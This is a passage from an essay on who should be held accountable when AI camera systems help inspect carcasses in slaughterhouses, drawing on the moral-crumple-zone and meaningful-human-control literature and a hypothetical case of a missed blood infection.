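Either kind of appeal works better if the owner knows the reasons for the decision. An owner can dispute the claim that three abscesses show an infection has spread, but can hardly dispute a score of 0.83. But a camera keeps a photograph that a second veterinarian can examine, whereas an inspector's glance leaves no record. The right to appeal is a good reason to have a person explain condemnations and hear objections, but a weaker reason to have a person make every initial decision. The right also does little for consumers, who cannot appeal because they never learn that somebody has passed a doubtful carcass.

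Another concern is that official power could pass to private companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how software moves discretion from officials who deal with the public to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private suppliers. They cite contractors for American welfare programmes who could not or would not explain their systems' mistakes. The conflict of interest is more direct in a slaughterhouse, because a plant that owns the camera earns more when the camera clears more meat. This is a strong reason not to let the plant's equipment make the final decision, and it fits the *Glickman* ruling that plant employees cannot replace federal inspectors. The objection is weaker when the agency owns, tests and controls the camera.

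### Refusing an order

A veterinarian can refuse to pass a carcass even if a manager demands it, but software will pass more carcasses if the manager loosens its threshold. If only the agency can change the threshold, however, the software may be less vulnerable to pressure than some people, who can be worn down by daily arguments with a manager. A person who can refuse is most valuable when somebody with control over the system wants to misuse it, but the veterinarian has to notice the problem in time to refuse.

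Some people also argue that consumers trust human inspectors more. When the inspectors' union, AFGE, appealed the trial court's ruling in *Veneman*, it said that federal inspectors protect consumers better than industry employees do. That is the union's opinion, not survey evidence, and it compares two groups of people rather than people with machines. Even if consumers do trust human inspectors more, that would be a poor reason to keep an inspector who had no time to inspect.

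### When a signature hides the machine's decision

Critics of human sign-off often begin by arguing that inspectors are inconsistent. Stevens (2025), in *Fabricating the line between humans and AI*, predicts that AI could assess carcasses more consistently than any person could through a whole shift. Stevens, a lawyer for the food industry, gives no data, but Swedish meat inspection records and the European survey of veterinarians support the claim that inspectors differ. Inconsistency is a good reason to let software do more of the detecting, but it doesn't justify leaving nobody accountable, because a camera system can make the same error consistently.

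A human signature can also hide the fact that a machine determined the outcome. Suppose a veterinarian approves 1,000 carcasses an hour by pressing a button whenever the camera shows a green light. The records will list 1,000 human decisions an hour, although the camera's output determined nearly all of them. An auditor who trusts the records may then examine the veterinarian's training and never test the camera.

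Sparrow described this problem in fighter aircraft, where the pilot decides whether to fire but relies on a computer for the most important fact, whether the other plane is friendly or hostile. Sparrow also predicted that some decisions would become too fast for people to make, and inspection on chicken processing lines is already close to that point.

### The moral crumple zone

A person who signs off on a decision without real control over it may also take the blame for everyone else. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" who protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

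Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the gauge the operators relied on was misleading. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident, and had kept the reactor running. Newspapers blamed the operators anyway, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor.

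The operators did make serious mistakes, and Elish does not deny it, but she argues that blaming them alone lets the designers, managers and regulators escape attention. The same happened after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Porter and colleagues think the safety driver was certainly negligent, but note that she alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures. Prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving division.

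Elish and others chose these famous accidents because they illustrate the problem, so they cannot show how often it occurs. But the conditions that produced it also exist on a slaughter line. The inspector is easy to identify, has a formal duty to stop bad meat, and often depends on equipment that someone else selected.

Some researchers in healthcare want AI to present information without recommending decisions until product liability law changes. This would reduce the pressure on a doctor to follow bad advice. It would help less on a slaughter line, because an inspector may take the absence of an alert as a recommendation to pass the carcass.

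### What if the machine is safer?

Requiring a person to make the final decision can lead to deaths if the machine detects more than the person does. Suppose a plant handles 1,000 contaminated carcasses a year and its camera flags 900 of them, but the plant may reject a carcass only after a person confirms the flag. If the person confirms 80% of these flags, the plant rejects 720 carcasses and sells 180 that the camera had identified as contaminated. In checks on stunning, the wait for a person to confirm the flag would itself cause suffering.

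According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, the philosophers Simpson and Müller think society should accept some accidents for which nobody is to blame, such as a bridge collapsing even though everyone involved took reasonable precautions. AI that makes mistakes is likewise acceptable if it reduces the total risk, minimises the risk to each individual, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. The condition about individuals matters because a camera could reduce illness overall but increase it among one plant's customers.

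Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable precautions are for a bridge, while people still disagree about what they are for AI. This is a fair objection to a new and poorly tested system. It is much weaker once a system has passed realistic tests in several plants, because regulators can then write a standard based on the results.

The 180 carcasses in the example also went on sale because a person could cancel correct flags too easily. A person can be accountable without being able to cancel flags so easily, and requiring a reason to clear a flagged carcass would make it harder. A human veto should be judged by its effect on safety, separately from who has to explain the results.

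### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which many governments and campaigners agreed that people should control decisions to kill but could not say exactly what control meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control, called tracking and tracing.

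Tracking means the system responds to the facts and human reasons that matter, and would still do so if circumstances changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. It did well on ordinary photographs, in which most wolves stood in snow, but would have misclassified a husky in snow as a wolf. A carcass camera could fail in the same way if most of its diseased training examples came from a plant with yellowish lamps. The developer could check for this by testing the camera on healthy carcasses under yellow light and diseased ones under white light.

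Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, how it may affect others, and that people may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. This person need not be present when the system makes a mistake. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but is responsible for having decided to drink before driving. Similarly, a manager who doubles the line speed may be responsible when, months later, a veterinarian cannot see a problem because the line is moving too fast.

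The official veterinarian also has a duty to find out, before the line starts, which diseases the camera can detect and whether there will be time to look for the others. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar point about pilots, who normally defer to an automatic collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. Pilots should find out before take-off whether the system will let them do the right thing. They may rely on engineers and inspectors for much of that check, and designers must make the check possible.

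This account explains well how someone can sit beside a machine without controlling it, while someone in an office does control it. But its tracing condition requires only one person with the right understanding, who might be an engineer at the supplier with no authority to slow the line. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve a bad goal. A plant's managers might fully understand its camera and set it to flag as little as possible to save on trimming. A public authority therefore has to decide whose reasons the system should track, and should include those of the people who eat the meat.

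### Accountability held by organisations

Another approach is to make the developer, the plant and the agency each answer for the part they control. The developer would have to test the system, publish its error rates and state the conditions under which they hold. The plant would have to keep to those conditions, maintain the equipment and log every change to its settings. The agency would have to decide whether the tests were good enough, audit the results and explain its decision to the public. Liability would give the companies a financial reason to be careful, and strict liability could let victims receive compensation without a long search for the person at fault.

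Dividing the work creates its own risks. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, lists three ways responsibilities fail: nobody has the task, two parties have the same task, or the party with the task does not know it. A camera lens, for example, could go uncleaned because the plant assumes the supplier's technician cleans it, because each of two shifts leaves it to the other, or because a new cleaner was never told that it is part of the job. A contract should name the person who cleans the lens and the person who checks it.

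Large organisations also make it easy for individuals to avoid blame, because each contributes only a little. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that this "problem of many hands" existed long before AI. They argue that people who can regularly escape blame have less incentive to prevent harm. A company might treat compensation as an ordinary business cost, especially if it is insured.

The best solution is probably to give organisations duties and also make a named person accountable for each major decision about the system. A senior official would approve each combination of camera, line speed and number of inspectors, and a plant manager would sign for keeping to those terms. Unlike the veterinarian on the line, both would have weeks to study the evidence and the power to say no. The agency should also name somebody who answers for decisions not to inspect. In the Joriki outbreak, a low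 risk ranking helped to keep inspectors away, and there was no signature on a carcass to show who should explain their absence.

### A diseased carcass and 0.8 seconds

In a hypothetical case, a camera system clears a pig carcass with a blood infection. The signs, swollen lymph nodes and small spots of bleeding, were rare in the system's training data. The official veterinarian has 0.8 seconds to look at the carcass and the screen, sees a green light and signs the carcass off. Twelve people who eat the pork fall ill, and a laboratory matches the bacteria to that carcass.

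The veterinarian's approval was one cause of the illnesses if the meat could not have left the plant without it. Other causes included the camera's error, the line speed and perhaps undercooking. The positions differ on what this implies about accountability.

| Position | Veterinarian | Plant | Supplier | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named person decides | Answers for the approval | Answers if it interfered | Answers if it hid a fault | Answers for the veterinarian's training |
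| Responsibility gap | Not to blame without control | Perhaps not to blame if it followed the instructions | Perhaps not to blame if it disclosed the limits | Should not have allowed a system for which nobody can answer |
| Moral crumple zone | At risk of taking everyone's blame | Must explain the line speed | Must explain the display | Must explain why it relied on the signature |
| Accept gaps if risk falls | Not to blame if reasonably careful | Must take all reasonable precautions | Must make errors as rare as feasible | Must show that the risk fell |
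| Meaningful human control | Responsible for what they could understand and change | Responsible for conditions it knowingly created | Responsible for making the limits understandable | Responsible for checking that control was real |
| Accountability of organisations | Explains what they saw and did | Answers for speed, settings and maintenance | Answers for defects and poor testing | Answers publicly for the approval |

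The first position is the hardest to defend in this case, because it puts most of the burden on the person with the least time. Porter and colleagues say that a role should be achievable with the support available, and this one was not. But having only 0.8 seconds does not fully excuse the veterinarian. Investigators could show other veterinarians 100 carcasses with the same signs, mixed in with healthy ones, at the same speed. If the other veterinarians caught five, it would be unfair to blame this one for missing one. If they caught 90, this veterinarian would have more to explain, although even careful people would miss one in ten.

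Investigators should also find out what happened before that day. A veterinarian who had warned the agency in writing that the line was too fast did much of what a professional can do. One who knew that proper inspection was impossible and had a safe way to object, but signed for months without saying anything, bears some responsibility, even if nobody could have spotted the infection in time.

The main evidence of the plant's responsibility is the log of line speeds, threshold changes and lens cleaning. If the supplier had tested the camera at 400 pigs an hour and the plant ran it at 1,100, the plant should be accountable for exceeding the tested speed. If the plant followed the supplier's instructions exactly, investigators should examine the supplier more closely. They would need the version of the software that was running, the number of blood infections in its training and test images,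 and any earlier complaints about missed infections. A warning on page 80 of the manual would be a weak defence for the supplier if the screen showed a green light that seemed to mean the pig was free of disease.

The agency would have to produce the evidence it used to approve the arrangement. If it never asked how many diseased carcasses a veterinarian could catch in 0.8 seconds, it approved a safeguard without knowing whether it worked. Simpson and Müller's position would require further evidence, such as illness rates or careful re-inspections from before and after the plant installed the camera. If these showed that the system had halved the number of unfit carcasses on sale, that would be a good reason to keep the camera, and perhaps to blame nobody for a rare error that everyone had taken reasonable care to prevent. The twelve people who fell ill would still deserve compensation and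 an explanation, which should not have to come from the veterinarian alone.
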